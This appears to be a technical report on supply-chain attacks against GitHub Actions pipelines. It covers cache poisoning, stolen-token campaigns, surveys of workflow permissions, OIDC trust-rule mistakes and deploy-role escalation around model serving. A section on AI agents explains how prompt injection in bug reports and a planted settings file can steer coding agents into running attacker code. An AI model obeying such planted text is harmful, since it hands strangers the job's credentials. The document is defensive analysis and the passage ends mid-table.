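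His code filled the cache with junk until it exceeded the 10 GB limit. Three weeks earlier, GitHub had begun to delete old entries as soon as a cache passed that limit, so the project's genuine files disappeared at once and his altered versions took their place. The next day, a scheduled job that updates software libraries restored the altered files and sent him the access token of the project's bot account.

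Khan stopped there and described the remaining steps without carrying them out. The bot could label pull requests in the main Angular repository but couldn't change the code. An attacker would have had to wait until the maintainers approved one of the bot's pull requests and then replace its contents before they merged it. Angular normally cancelled approvals when a pull request changed, but it made an exception for this bot. The attacker's code could then have stolen a key with administrator permissions over the repository.

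Google disabled the workflow the day after Khan's report, and later accepted his argument and paid him $31,337. The steps he carried out prove that a job with almost no permissions could lead to a valuable token. It is less certain that an attacker could have reached Angular's users, because the maintainers might have noticed the replaced change before merging it.

In June 2026, GitHub made the shared cache read-only for less trusted events, according to its summary of recent fixes. Jobs triggered by pull_request_target can still restore files from the cache but can't add or replace any. A workflow author can turn write access back on, but this brings back the risk. A release job can avoid the problem by ignoring the cache and downloading everything again, though this slows the build.

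### What anyone with write access can read

An attacker who steals the login or token of someone who can push code needs none of these faults. GitHub warns that any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. The website never displays a stored secret, but the user can push a workflow file that prints it. The chatbot's permission table listed developers as having no access to pipeline secrets, but on GitHub's default settings, every developer who can push a branch has that access.

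From September 2026, attackers in the Gheist campaign used stolen GitHub tokens to plant a workflow in every repository that each token could reach. McCarthy and Ramati of Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The workflow wrote the repository's secrets into its own log in encoded form, because GitHub masks only exact matches. The attackers' tool then downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. The workflow could read the secrets even though it gave its own pipeline token no permissions.

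Requiring review before merging doesn't prevent this, because the planted workflow can run from a new branch without being merged. An environment, which is a named set of secrets with its own access rules, protects secrets better. An owner can require a reviewer to approve each job before it gets the secrets, or allow only jobs from certain branches. Since late 2025, GitHub has applied the branch rules to the code that runs, not to the branch that a pull request came from. Gheist's tool also listed each repository's environments and tried to print their secrets, so an environment without rules adds little protection.

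Since July, GitHub has held workflow runs that look malicious in public repositories until a collaborator approves them in a logged-in web session (GitHub, 2026). A thief who has only a token can't give that approval. Every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for it. But GitHub doesn't hold runs in private repositories, so the planted workflows ran there. Hours later, someone used stolen cloud credentials to list the contents of some organisations' secret stores. A company that serves its own model probably keeps its deployment code in a private repository, which this protection doesn't cover.

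### Repositories targeted and repositories hit

Several campaigns in 2026 used stolen accounts to plant code in pipelines, and reports on them often count the repositories the attackers targeted rather than those where the code ran. In May, the Megalodon campaign put backdoors into GitHub repositories through their workflows. McCarthy and Ramati found that 57 of the accounts in Gheist's first phase had also been victims of Megalodon. Either the owners hadn't revoked the stolen tokens by September, or someone had stolen new ones.

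The GhostAction campaign first appeared in September 2025, when it affected 817 repositories and stole 3,325 secrets. It returned a year later, when more than 500 accounts committed its workflow to tens of thousands of repositories within about two days in October, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). The attackers used one developer's account to reach 318 repositories in 16 minutes. The 2026 figures count commits, so they don't show how many of the workflows ran or sent anything back.

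The wfx-loot attacks began on 10 November. The attackers first opened a harmless pull request in each repository to test whether a stolen token could write to it. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories with such a test (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*). Of the test requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account didn't own but could reach as a collaborator or a member of an organisation.

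The malicious code ran in at least 1,835 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. That is about 3% of those tested, and it is a minimum because the attackers usually deleted the run within a minute and outside researchers can't see private repositories. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* found that the attackers pushed the stealer only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it to run, which was in thousands of repositories. This contradicts the title of Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*, which suggests that the stealer reached every repository tested.

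GitHub had been holding suspicious public runs since July, but this code still ran, possibly because the attackers often avoided creating new workflow files. StepSecurity found the stealer in existing workflows and in ordinary scripts that pipelines already ran, and a run of a familiar workflow probably looks less suspicious. The stealer collected secrets and cloud credentials, including tokens for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also tried to create new ways into the victim's cloud accounts that would keep working after the victim changed passwords and keys.

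Some of the stolen tokens had excess permissions. StepSecurity traced 173 of the test requests to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app from Fly.io, a hosting company, so the app could act for users who had connected their accounts. The app could write to code, workflows and pull requests, enough access for every step of the attack. StepSecurity found no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io and doesn't know how the attackers got the tokens.

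Aikido thinks different people were probably behind GhostAction and wfx-loot, but their victims overlapped. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attackers put their code into workflow files that the GhostAction attackers had planted. The owners of those repositories evidently hadn't removed the October GhostAction workflow before the wfx-loot attack in November.

### AI agents that read strangers' text

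Many projects now run AI agents in their workflows to sort bug reports, review pull requests or repair failed tests. GitHub made its own product for this, Agentic Workflows, generally available in October 2026. These agents read what people have written and act on it with the job's tools and credentials.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. A stranger can therefore write a bug report that contains instructions for the agent, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent follows them and can run commands, the stranger gains whatever access the job has. Researchers disclosed weaknesses of this kind in several projects during 2026. They resemble the unsafe branch names, but the usual fix, storing the text in a variable, protects only the shell. The agent still reads the text and may obey it.

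Some attacks don't need to manipulate the model. ChainDrop added a settings file to every repository it could reach, and the file made the coding agent Claude Code run the attacker's program at the start of a session. An agent that works on a stranger's pull request should therefore take its settings from the project's default branch.

Projects can limit the damage by restricting what the agent's job may do. An agent that sorts bug reports can work with a read-only token and no deployment secrets, and write its suggested label to a file. A separate job can then check that the label is one of the permitted ones before applying it. This works less well for agents that write code, because a program can't easily check whether a code change is harmless, so a person still has to review it.

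Allowing only trusted people to start the agent gives limited protection, because a maintainer may still ask it to look into a bug report written by a stranger. An intruder can also steal the credential the job uses to call the model. If the company has a gateway, giving the job a virtual key with a small budget limits how much the thief can spend.

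## What surveys of pipelines have measured

Researchers have looked for these faults in hundreds of thousands of public repositories. Their figures for excessive token permissions range from 42.7% to 99.8%, mainly because some counted workflows while others counted jobs or whole repositories. Most checked whether a workflow file limits the token but did not check what access the token actually had.

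### Workflows that don't limit their token

The highest and oldest figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which found that 99.8% of 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories could write to their repository as well as read it. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow this access unless its author asked for less, so the result mostly reflects that default. The sample excluded repositories whose workflows neither changed the repository nor called GitHub's API, but the default applied to those too.

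Later studies counted workflows without a permissions declaration, which limits what the pipeline token can do. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin compared 18,938 workflows as they stood in December 2022 and in September 2024. The share without a declaration fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. Only 9.5% set permissions for individual jobs, as GitHub recommends. Cases of possible command injection rose from 102 to 114, and cases of carelessly handled secrets from 2,345 to 2,617, but neither increase was statistically significant. They followed the same files, so their results don't cover workflows written since 2022.

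Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, found no declaration in 71.2% of the 382 workflows they sampled from 27,863 files in active Java, Python and C++ projects. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the two studies roughly agree.

A workflow without a permissions declaration doesn't necessarily have too much access. Abrokwah and Ghaleb assume that such a workflow can write to everything, but that isn't true in repositories with the read-only default that GitHub introduced in 2023. This setting isn't stored in the workflow file, so the same workflow may be able to change the code in one repository but only read it in another.

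Huang and Lin chose only repositories created before 2023, which started with the old default. Their 74.9% is therefore probably a better estimate of the share with write access than the 71.2%, which comes from a sample that includes repositories created as late as December 2024. Counting declarations also misses any workflow that declares far broader permissions than it needs.

### Steps that hold each other's permissions

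All the steps in a job share one pipeline token, so a step that only checks spelling can publish a release if another step needs that permission. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) measured how often this happens, using StepSecurity's list of the permissions each action needs. It counted a job as over-privileged if at least one step needed fewer permissions than the job's steps needed together. In the revised version of the paper, which uses data from October 2026, 5,986 of 12,915 jobs (46.3%) from GitHub's most-starred repositories were over-privileged.

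The percentage would be much higher without the jobs that couldn't be assessed. Only 6,175 jobs had several steps with known permissions, and 97% of those were over-privileged. The calculation assumes that each job has exactly the permissions its steps need, so a job can count as over-privileged even if its developer declared its permissions perfectly. To avoid this, the developer would have to split the job into smaller ones, which couldn't share files directly.

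Many of the surplus permissions are also harmless in a public repository. Moazen and colleagues ran 39 of the over-privileged jobs and recorded which permissions each step used. They confirmed surplus permissions in 38 jobs, but in only 14 when they excluded permission to read public content. If that proportion held for the whole dataset, the 46.3% would fall to about 17%, but it may not hold because they picked the 39 jobs for variety. In a private repository, permission to read the code is valuable to an attacker, so the 46.3% figure is more relevant to a company that keeps its deployment code private.

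The researchers also tested whether an attacker could use the surplus permissions. They copied ten jobs from eight repositories and replaced one action in each job with a malicious version. All ten attacks worked on an ordinary runner, including one designed to steal a model provider's key from Dify, a platform for building AI applications. The tests show what a malicious action can do with surplus permissions, but not how often attackers manage to get one into a job, because the researchers put it there themselves.

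### Machine-learning and Python projects

Mitiga is the only one of these sources to study AI projects specifically. It scanned 10,000 machine-learning repositories, chosen by GitHub topics such as "pytorch" and "llm". It found over-privileged tokens in 42.7% of them, meaning that a workflow inherits full permissions or grants write access it doesn't need. It found unpinned actions in 68.4%, meaning that a workflow refers to an action by a movable tag or branch, or by a shortened commit identifier. Mitiga is a security company, and it explains little about its method. It doesn't say how it recognised inherited permissions, which depend on a setting outside the workflow file, or how many of the 10,000 repositories had any workflows.

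The 42.7% is surprisingly low. Mitiga counts a repository if any of its workflows has the fault, which should produce a higher percentage than counting workflows. In Abrokwah and Ghaleb's data, the average project has 3.6 workflow files. If 30% of workflows had a fault and the faults were spread at random, about 72% of such projects would have at least one. So Mitiga must have used a narrower definition than a missing declaration, or included many repositories with no workflows. Its figures are not good evidence that AI projects are safer than others.

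A larger scan, *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), covered 152,000 repositories that publish Python packages and have workflow files. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news aggregator for developers, 102,000 of them had excessive permissions, 86,000 had unpinned actions, and 44,000 still published their packages with a stored token, even though PyPI offers a form of federated sign-in. Some repositories had more than one of these faults.

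| Study | What it counted | What it treated as excess permissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues | workflows | write access, usually by default | 99.8% |
| Huang and Lin | workflows in 2024 | no declaration | 74.9% |
| Abrokwah and Ghaleb | workflows | no declaration | 71.2% |
| *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* | repositories | a warning from the scanner zizmor | 67% |
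| Moazen and colleagues | jobs | a step holds permissions that only another step needs | 46.3% |
| Mitiga | repositories | inherited full permissions or unnecessary write access | 42.7% |

The fall from 99.8% to 42.7% therefore doesn't show that pipelines became safer. The best evidence of improvement is the drop of about ten percentage points that Huang and Lin measured over two years, because they ran the same test on the same workflows both times.

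### Unpinned actions and dangerous triggers

Few projects pin actions to exact commits. Koishybayev and colleagues found that about 1% of references to third-party actions used a commit identifier. Abrokwah and Ghaleb found that 6.3% of workflows had at least one third-party action pinned this way. The rate was 15.8% for Java projects and 2.7% for Python projects. The low Python rate matters here because so much AI software is written in Python.

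Abrokwah and Ghaleb also give a much more favourable figure, finding that only 5.8% of workflows break their rule against unpinned third-party actions. But 93.7% of the same workflows refer to at least one action by tag, so the rule evidently ignores most tags, even though the tj-actions attack relied on them.

Estimates for the `pull_request_target` fault, where a privileged job runs untrusted code, vary even more. Mitiga reports unsafe use of `pull_request_target` or `workflow_run` in 27.2% of repositories, while Abrokwah and Ghaleb found no privileged job exposed to a fork's code among their 382 workflows. Koishybayev and colleagues found that only 3.5% of repositories used `pull_request_target`, safely or not. Both events may have become more common since then, but Mitiga probably counted many workflows that use them without running untrusted code.

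Koishybayev and colleagues also found that 23.7% of workflows start on a pull request and use code from the repository. Since workflows started by pull requests from forks get no secrets, this matters most on self-hosted runners. They found 565 public repositories with self-hosted runners, 292 of which ran workflows on pull requests.

### How far scanners agree

Much of this variation comes from the scanners. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) ran nine open-source scanners on the same 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories of large technology companies. They sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten types of weakness. The table shows how many workflows each scanner flagged for five of these types. A dash means the scanner has no rule for that type.

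| Scanner | Excessive permissions | Command injection | Privileged triggers | Exposed secrets | Unpinned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 1,600 | 5 | 11 | – | 2,178 |
| zizmor | 1,046 | 432 | 184 | 48 | 959 |
| poutine | 47 | 61 | 112 | 0 | – |
| actionlint | 24 | 21 | – | 0 | – |
| semgrep | – | 128 | 10 | – | – |
| ggshield | – | – | – | 4 | – |
| scharf | – | – | – | – | 2,161 |
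| pinny | – | – | – | – | 2,083 |
| frizbee | – | – | – | – | 1,645 |

Actionlint flagged about 1% of the workflows for excessive permissions, while Scorecard flagged 59%. Scorecard flags any file that lacks a top-level permissions declaration, whereas poutine checks permissions only in risky situations, such as when outsiders can trigger the workflow. Zizmor flags any workflow that uses a privileged trigger, while semgrep looks for a job that also fetches an outsider's code. A survey that used zizmor would therefore report 18 times as many workflows with dangerous triggers as one that used semgrep.

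A scanner can have a rule for a weakness and still miss it. Zizmor has rules for all ten types of weakness, but it reported no components with known vulnerabilities in these workflows, while Poutine reported 121.

Fares and colleagues also labelled 54 workflows by hand to check the scanners' accuracy. They confirmed 448 weaknesses, 330 of them unpinned actions. On the seven types that both zizmor and poutine cover, zizmor found 59% of the confirmed weaknesses, but only 23% of its reports were correct. Poutine found only 11% of the weaknesses, but 57% of its reports were correct. The sample contains just three privileged triggers, one of the most dangerous faults, so it gives little evidence of how well scanners detect them.

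The scanners that specialise in unpinned actions did much better. Scharf found 90% of them with almost no false positives, whereas zizmor found only 14%. The Python survey relied on zizmor, so it may have missed many unpinned actions.

Fares and colleagues recommend running at least actionlint and poutine, and adding a specialised scanner for unpinned actions. In their own results, however, Scorecard seems better at detecting excessive permissions, injection and privileged triggers. It found 60% of the confirmed weaknesses in these categories and poutine found 4%, so a clean report from poutine alone is weak evidence that a workflow is safe. Seven of the nine scanners typically take less than half a second per workflow, so a project can easily run several.

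### Fixes that never reach older branches

A project can fix a workflow on its default branch and leave the fault in the branches it keeps for older releases. In *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 69,865 security fixes in 24,238 projects and checked whether each had reached the project's release branches. Of 474,490 branches, 47.3% still had the fault and another 36.1% didn't contain the workflow file. Among the branches that did contain the file, 74.0% had the fault.

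Projects with many branches dominate these percentages. Only 29.6% of the projects had any branch that a fix had not reached, but those projects averaged 31 such branches each. Many of the branches were still in use. In a random sample, 53.7% of the vulnerable ones had received a commit in the previous two years.

Among branches that contained the workflow, developers had left unpinned actions in 91.6% of those affected, excessive permissions in 81.7%, and dangerous triggers in 33.0%. Branches that had the fix often received it through a general merge. The researchers could identify only 19,476 deliberate transfers of a fix, with a median delay of 243 days.

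An outsider can't easily exploit most of these old copies, because `pull_request_target` and comment events run the corrected version on the default branch. The old version runs mainly when someone with write access pushes to the release branch, for example to publish a patch. If an attacker has taken over an action that the old workflow uses, that push will run the attacker's code with access to any secrets the release job has.

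The study also depends on zizmor. Two of the researchers checked the scanner on 200 randomly chosen files and judged 96.8% of its reports correct, compared with 23% in the study by Fares and colleagues. Ma and colleagues used a newer version and included unpinned actions, but they also seem to have accepted zizmor's own definition of a weakness. The fault with the highest rate in their study, 93.6%, is a checkout step that leaves the pipeline token on the runner's disk. Fares and colleagues class this as an artifact-integrity weakness, a type that zizmor reported in 72% of their workflows but human reviewers confirmed in only 6 of 54.

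The project owners' responses are a more practical test. Ma and colleagues reported 176 missing fixes to the projects' developers, who confirmed or fixed 44. The other reports weren't necessarily wrong, since they may have gone unread.

### From a flagged file to a model service

All these studies used public repositories, but companies usually keep the code that deploys their services in private ones. Private repositories could be less secure, because their owners don't expect outsiders, or more secure, because a security team enforces central rules. Even in public repositories, researchers can't see settings that only the owner can view. Kubo, Kanei and colleagues (2026), in *Action Required*, had to leave out six of GitHub's 16 recommended security practices because public data doesn't show whether a project follows them. Across 338,812 repositories, adoption of the five practices they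 measured ranged from 0.6% to 52.9%. They also surveyed 102 developers, and for one practice, 71.6% of those who hadn't adopted it were unaware of it.

A workflow file also doesn't show whether the workflow still runs. In *Beyond the YAML File*, Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman (2026) revisited 946 repositories from a dataset of projects that had used GitHub Actions. They found recorded runs in only 765, partly because GitHub deletes old records. Some of the faults the other surveys found are probably in workflows that nobody uses. Others may be in active workflows that an outsider can't start, or that hold nothing worth stealing. None of the surveys tested how many flagged workflows an attacker could exploit.

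None of these surveys traced a workflow to a running model. A machine-learning repository may contain course exercises or research code, and many projects use pipelines only for testing. Abrokwah and Ghaleb cite earlier work, apparently on Android apps, in which only about 10% of projects deployed anything through GitHub Actions. When a project does deploy a model, the most important permissions may belong to the deploy role, which the company defines in its cloud account. A workflow with a read-only pipeline token can still use that role to replace the model.

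## How a pipeline signs in to the cloud and deploys

A pipeline job must prove to the cloud provider that it is allowed to use the deploy role. It can present a stored key, or it can use federated sign-in, in which GitHub confirms the job's identity and the cloud provider issues a new credential.

To set up a stored key, an administrator creates a credential in the cloud account and copies it into the repository's secrets. The job then presents the same key on every run, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect*. The cloud provider can't tell whether a request with that key comes from the deployment job, another job or a thief's laptop. With federated sign-in, the repository holds no such key, and the job receives credentials that soon expire.

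Some model providers accept federated sign-in too. Aembit, which sells access management for programs, now lets its customers' programs call OpenAI with short-lived tokens instead of a stored key. A gateway that used this would store one fewer provider key that could leak.

### The exchange, step by step

An administrator first registers GitHub as an issuer (a service whose signed statements the cloud account accepts) and writes a trust rule for the deploy role. Each deployment then goes as follows:

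1. The job asks GitHub for a signed statement about itself. Its workflow must grant the permission `id-token: write`.
2. GitHub returns the statement, which lists facts called claims, such as the repository, the branch and the event that started the job. GitHub's sample statement expires five minutes after issue.
3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider and names the role it wants.
4. The cloud provider checks the signature against GitHub's published keys and compares the claims with the trust rule.
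5. If everything matches, the cloud provider returns a short-lived credential for the role.

Despite its name, `id-token: write` doesn't let the job change anything in the repository. The job may still be able to replace the chatbot, even if its pipeline token can't edit any files.

GitHub describes the resulting credential as valid for a single job, but on AWS its lifetime depends on the duration requested. A sample log entry in Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) shows a request for a credential lasting 3,600 seconds (one hour). If that job finished in five minutes, someone who stole the credential could use it for another 55 minutes.

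The trust rule normally checks three claims. The issuer says who signed the statement. The audience names the service it is meant for, so that nobody can take a statement intended for one service and use it at another. The subject identifies the job. If the chatbot's company were called Acme, its rule on AWS might amount to this:

```
Role: chatbot-deploy
Allow sign-in if
  issuer   = token.actions.githubusercontent.com
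  audience = sts.amazonaws.com
  subject  = repo:acme/chatbot:ref:refs/heads/main
```

According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the last part of the subject depends on how the job runs. It is normally the name of a branch or tag, but for a pull request event it is "pull_request". If the job uses an environment, the subject includes the environment's name and omits the branch. A rule that checks only for the production environment therefore accepts a job from any branch, unless the environment has its own branch rules.

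### When the trust rule accepts too many jobs

All github.com customers normally share one issuer, so checking the issuer proves only that a statement came from GitHub. Google Cloud warns against relying on that check alone. Checking the audience doesn't keep strangers out either, because a job can request any audience. If the rule doesn't check the subject, anyone with a GitHub account can sign in to the company's deploy role by running a workflow in their own repository. They need the role's name and account number, but many projects publish both in their workflow files.

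A wildcard in the subject can be nearly as bad. The table shows who qualifies under different conditions.

| Subject condition | Jobs that qualify |
|---|---|
| none, or `*` | any job on GitHub |
| `repo:acme*` | any job in Acme's repositories, or in those of any other account whose name begins with "acme" |
| `repo:acme/*` | any job in Acme's repositories, including forgotten test projects |
| `repo:acme/chatbot:*` | any job in the chatbot's repository, on any branch |
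| `repo:acme/chatbot:environment:production` | jobs that use the production environment, from any branch it allows |
| `repo:acme/chatbot:ref:refs/heads/main` | jobs on the main branch that use no environment |

The pattern `repo:acme*` lacks the slash in `repo:acme/*`, so an outsider can match it by registering an organisation called "acme-support". The 2024 Insomni'Hack talk *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* gives an example of this mistake and notes that the exposed roles are typically privileged deployment roles.

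The slash excludes outsiders, but the role is still open to too many people inside the organisation. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* points out that anyone who can write to one of the organisation's repositories can run a workflow there and take on the role. It recommends giving such a shared role minimal permissions.

GitHub's guide for AWS includes an example rule that accepts every job in a repository. Under that rule, an intruder with a stolen developer token could plant a workflow on a new branch, as the Gheist attackers did, and sign in to the deploy role without merging anything. A pull request from a fork normally can't do this, because its read-only token doesn't let it request a signed statement.

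Some wildcards were a response to a technical limit rather than the result of carelessness. Classmethod explains that AWS users couldn't require both a particular branch and a particular environment, because the token's subject contains only one of them. Many therefore used a wildcard that accepted any branch or environment in the repository.

### Faulty rules that researchers found

In 2023, researchers at the monitoring software company Datadog searched public workflow files and collected the names of more than 500 AWS roles from over 275 accounts. They then tried to sign in to each role from an unrelated repository and succeeded with "a number" of them, but didn't publish how many. Researchers at the dating company Tinder ran a similar test and also found roles open to outside repositories. They named a missing subject check as the most common fault.

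One of the roles that Datadog entered belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS). The agency had written a correct subject check in Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from text files, but had put the subject and audience checks in two blocks with the same name. Terraform kept only the second block, so the live rule checked only the audience. A reviewer reading the file could easily have missed this.

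The GDS role could read and change every repository in an AWS account that held backup copies of the agency's code, some of it private. GDS fixed the rule within 26 hours and found no sign in its logs that anyone had exploited it. Tampered code would have reached public services only if the agency had restored it from the backup. GDS also removed the role's permission to read the copies, because the backup job only needs to write them.

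Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reports the same problem beyond GitHub, with Terraform Cloud, GitLab and Microsoft Defender. It also identifies more than twenty vendors that offer this kind of sign-in to AWS.

### What the providers changed

Since June 2025, AWS has refused to create a role that trusts GitHub without checking the subject. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* adds that the same test applies when someone edits a trust rule. AWS doesn't re-examine existing rules, so a faulty role from 2023 keeps working until someone changes it. Google Cloud has a similar check. A user's post on its forum, *GitHub and workload-identity-pools providers create-oidc INVALID_ARGUMENT error*, quotes an error message saying that the condition must refer to at least one claim. Both checks make administrators write a condition, but neither provider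 says it rejects conditions that are too broad.

In February 2026, AWS began letting trust rules check more GitHub claims, so a rule can now require both a branch and an environment (AWS, 2026). GitHub's guide for AWS still lists custom claims as unavailable, so teams that follow it may keep using wildcards.

Another weakness affects even exact rules. If a company gives up its GitHub name, whoever registers it next can create a repository with the same name as the company's and produce the same subject. GitHub (2026) therefore added permanent ID numbers to the subject, as in `repo:acme@123456/chatbot@456789`. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use this format automatically. Older ones keep the old format unless their owners opt in, which requires updating their trust rules to match.

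The original version of this fix joined the name and number with a hyphen, but "acme-123456" is also a valid organisation name. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes how an attacker could have registered that name and waited for Acme to opt in. GitHub withdrew the announcement after six hours and later switched to the @ sign, which can't appear in a GitHub name.

Since 2022, companies on GitHub's enterprise plan have been able to get their own issuer address. A role that trusts only this address rejects outsiders even if it has no subject check.

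### Why a deploy role can do more than its permissions suggest

Whoever deploys a program chooses the code that runs under the program's identity. In the chatbot's permission table, the deploy role has read-only access to the model bucket. But if the company followed Google's vLLM guide and gave the serving account the objectUser role, an intruder with the deploy role could start a container under the serving account and overwrite the weights.

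Each platform has a permission that carries this power:

| Platform | Permission | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | `iam:PassRole` | attach an existing role to a new machine, function or container |
| Google Cloud | `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` | attach an existing service account to a new resource |
| Kubernetes | create pods, or create or update deployments | start a container under any service account in the same namespace |

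On AWS and Google Cloud, the holder also needs permission to create the machine or function. Deploy roles usually have this permission because they are used to start programs.

An administrator can limit `iam:PassRole` to named roles. The chatbot's deploy role needs to pass only the serving role. If the permission uses a wildcard instead, the deploy role can pass any role that the chosen AWS service is allowed to use, which may include an administrator role.

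Google Cloud advises granting access to individual service accounts rather than to all of them in a project. Someone who can use every service account in a project can reach everything those accounts can reach, even in other projects. Those accounts may also be allowed to act as others, so an intruder can move from project to project. The default service accounts are particularly risky because many have the Editor role, which can change almost everything in a project. The permission to start a build in Cloud Build, `cloudbuild.builds.create`, can also give access to a service account, though its name doesn't suggest it.

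Kubernetes' basic permission system does not limit which service accounts a deployer can use within a namespace. Even someone who can update only one named deployment can change which service account its pods run under. The chatbot's deploy role has this permission. If the gateway runs in the same namespace, an intruder with the deploy role can start a pod under the gateway's account, or mount the secret that holds the provider keys. Running the gateway in a separate namespace prevents this.

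When code runs on a resource with an attached service account, Google Cloud identifies the code only as that account, so the logs may not show that someone else was acting through it. An investigator would find that the serving account had overwritten the weights and would have to work out separately who had deployed the code.

An intruder who controls a deploy role that can create new roles doesn't need to take over another existing identity. Wiz describes an intruder, tracked as UNC6426, who used a stolen GitHub token to get into a company's repositories and collect more pipeline secrets. The intruder then used the company's federated sign-in to get temporary AWS credentials for a pipeline role with excessive permissions. With that role, the intruder deployed a template for CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for setting up cloud resources, and the template created a new role with full administrator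 access. The intruder copied stored files, shut down servers and databases, and made private repositories public.

The temporary credentials would have expired soon, but the new role would have lasted until someone deleted it. A pipeline role without permission to create administrators would have stopped the attack at that point.

### A stranger's code with a valid sign-in

The August 2026 attack on @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen shows how much federated sign-in leaves unsolved. The package, which generates code for calling web services, had about 671,000 downloads a month. The project used trusted publishing, npm's version of federated sign-in, so attackers had no stored npm token to steal.

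The intruder posted a comment that made the release workflow publish code from the intruder's own pull request. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, shows that the workflow installed the dependencies specified by that code before publishing, in the same job that had the `id-token: write` permission. npm accepted the releases because the job ran in the project's repository and from its own release workflow. Corgea (2026) reports that the maintainer later confirmed the cause.

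The comment was supposed to make the job publish only a test version, numbered 0.0.0 followed by a commit identifier, but the intruder also used the job to publish ordinary releases. Of the ten malicious releases, two were test versions and eight had ordinary numbers in four release lines. npm offered one of the eight, 3.0.4, to everyone who asked for the latest version.

This was possible because, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, the installation step ran the intruder's script inside the job, where it could request publishing tokens and release any version. Benamou's *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (2026) reports that settings in the first test release named this workflow and package as targets.

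If the project had built the package in one job and published it from another, the installation script couldn't have requested tokens. But the publishing job would still have released the stranger's test version, because nothing checked who had written the comment.

A strict cloud trust rule wouldn't have helped either. A workflow triggered by a comment runs on the default branch, so the signed statement names that branch even if the job then fetches code from elsewhere. If the chatbot's deployment workflow had this fault, even the rule that accepts only `main` would admit the stranger's job. An environment that requires a person's approval could stop the job.

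Federated sign-in still limited the damage, because the job held no stored npm token for the script to copy. A copied token would have let the intruder keep publishing after the maintainer repaired the workflow, until someone revoked the token. Because the project used trusted publishing, the repair alone was enough to end the intruder's access to npm. But federated sign-in gives no protection when a trusted job runs an untrusted person's code, and the intruder published ten releases in 20 minutes of access.

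The last safe versions of openapi-react-query-codegen are 0.5.3, 1.6.2, 2.2.0 and 3.0.2, all older than the attack. Kennedy (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, also treated 2.2.1 and 3.0.3 as clean because they had no installation script, and recommended using a release from before 20:19 that day. But Sharma and Benamou found that 2.2.1 and 3.0.3 started the same malware through a different file.

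### What provenance proves

The malicious releases came with valid provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that published a package. Benamou writes that it "only shows the job ran in that repo". Provenance is useful against someone who steals a publishing token and uploads a package from a laptop, because that package would have none, but it doesn't show that a maintainer reviewed the code.

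Provenance records may not identify the code a package was built from. When a comment triggers a job, GitHub reports the latest commit on the default branch as the job's source, so the records for these releases probably pointed to the project's own clean code. Rebuilding the package from that commit and comparing it with the published version would have exposed the difference. Checking the file size would have too, since version 0.5.4 was 136 times larger than 0.5.3.

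StepSecurity calls this the third confirmed attack delivered through trusted publishing, after Bitwarden's command-line tool in April 2026 and AsyncAPI Generator in July. That count seems too low. In its entry for ChainDrop, StepSecurity reports that the first 11 packages also went out this way. Those packages had provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for grading how well a build process resists tampering. In May, an attacker also published malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages under the project's own identity, according to Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026).

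Malware can also create its own provenance records. Kennedy found that the program in the @7nohe releases could use a signed statement from a victim's pipeline to obtain a genuine signing certificate. It could then attach valid provenance records to other packages as it spread.

The same limits apply to container images. If the chatbot's cluster accepts only images with provenance from the company's repository, an intruder who has stolen the registry password can't run an altered image there, but one who tricks the company's build job into packing the wrong code still can.

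## Excess permissions in model platforms and clusters

The damage an intruder can do with one stolen identity depends on what that identity is allowed to do and which other identities it lets the intruder take over.

An identity's permission gap is the set of permissions it holds but doesn't use. Its reach is every resource it can read or overwrite, directly or by taking over other identities. An analyst can find the reach by following every "can read", "can overwrite" and "can act as" link from the identity, then doing the same for each identity those links lead to, until nothing new turns up.

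### The reach of the chatbot's serving account

The chatbot's serving account only needs to read its model bucket and download images from the registry. Suppose the company set the account up in a hurry, following Google's vLLM guide, so it can also overwrite the weights. It has the same access to the other team's bucket, because the chatbot's developers once tried out that team's model. It can read the request logs, because a developer needed them last spring to trace a fault. It can also write to the image registry, because the role someone chose for downloading images allows uploads.

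Counting reading and overwriting separately, the account holds seven permissions and uses two, so its permission gap is five.

The registry also stores the image of a maintenance program that runs in the cluster with administrator rights. An intruder who controls the serving account can overwrite that image. The next time the cluster starts the program, the intruder's code runs with administrator rights. It can then start a pod under the gateway account, which can read the provider keys.

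| Resource | Needed | Granted | How an intruder reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
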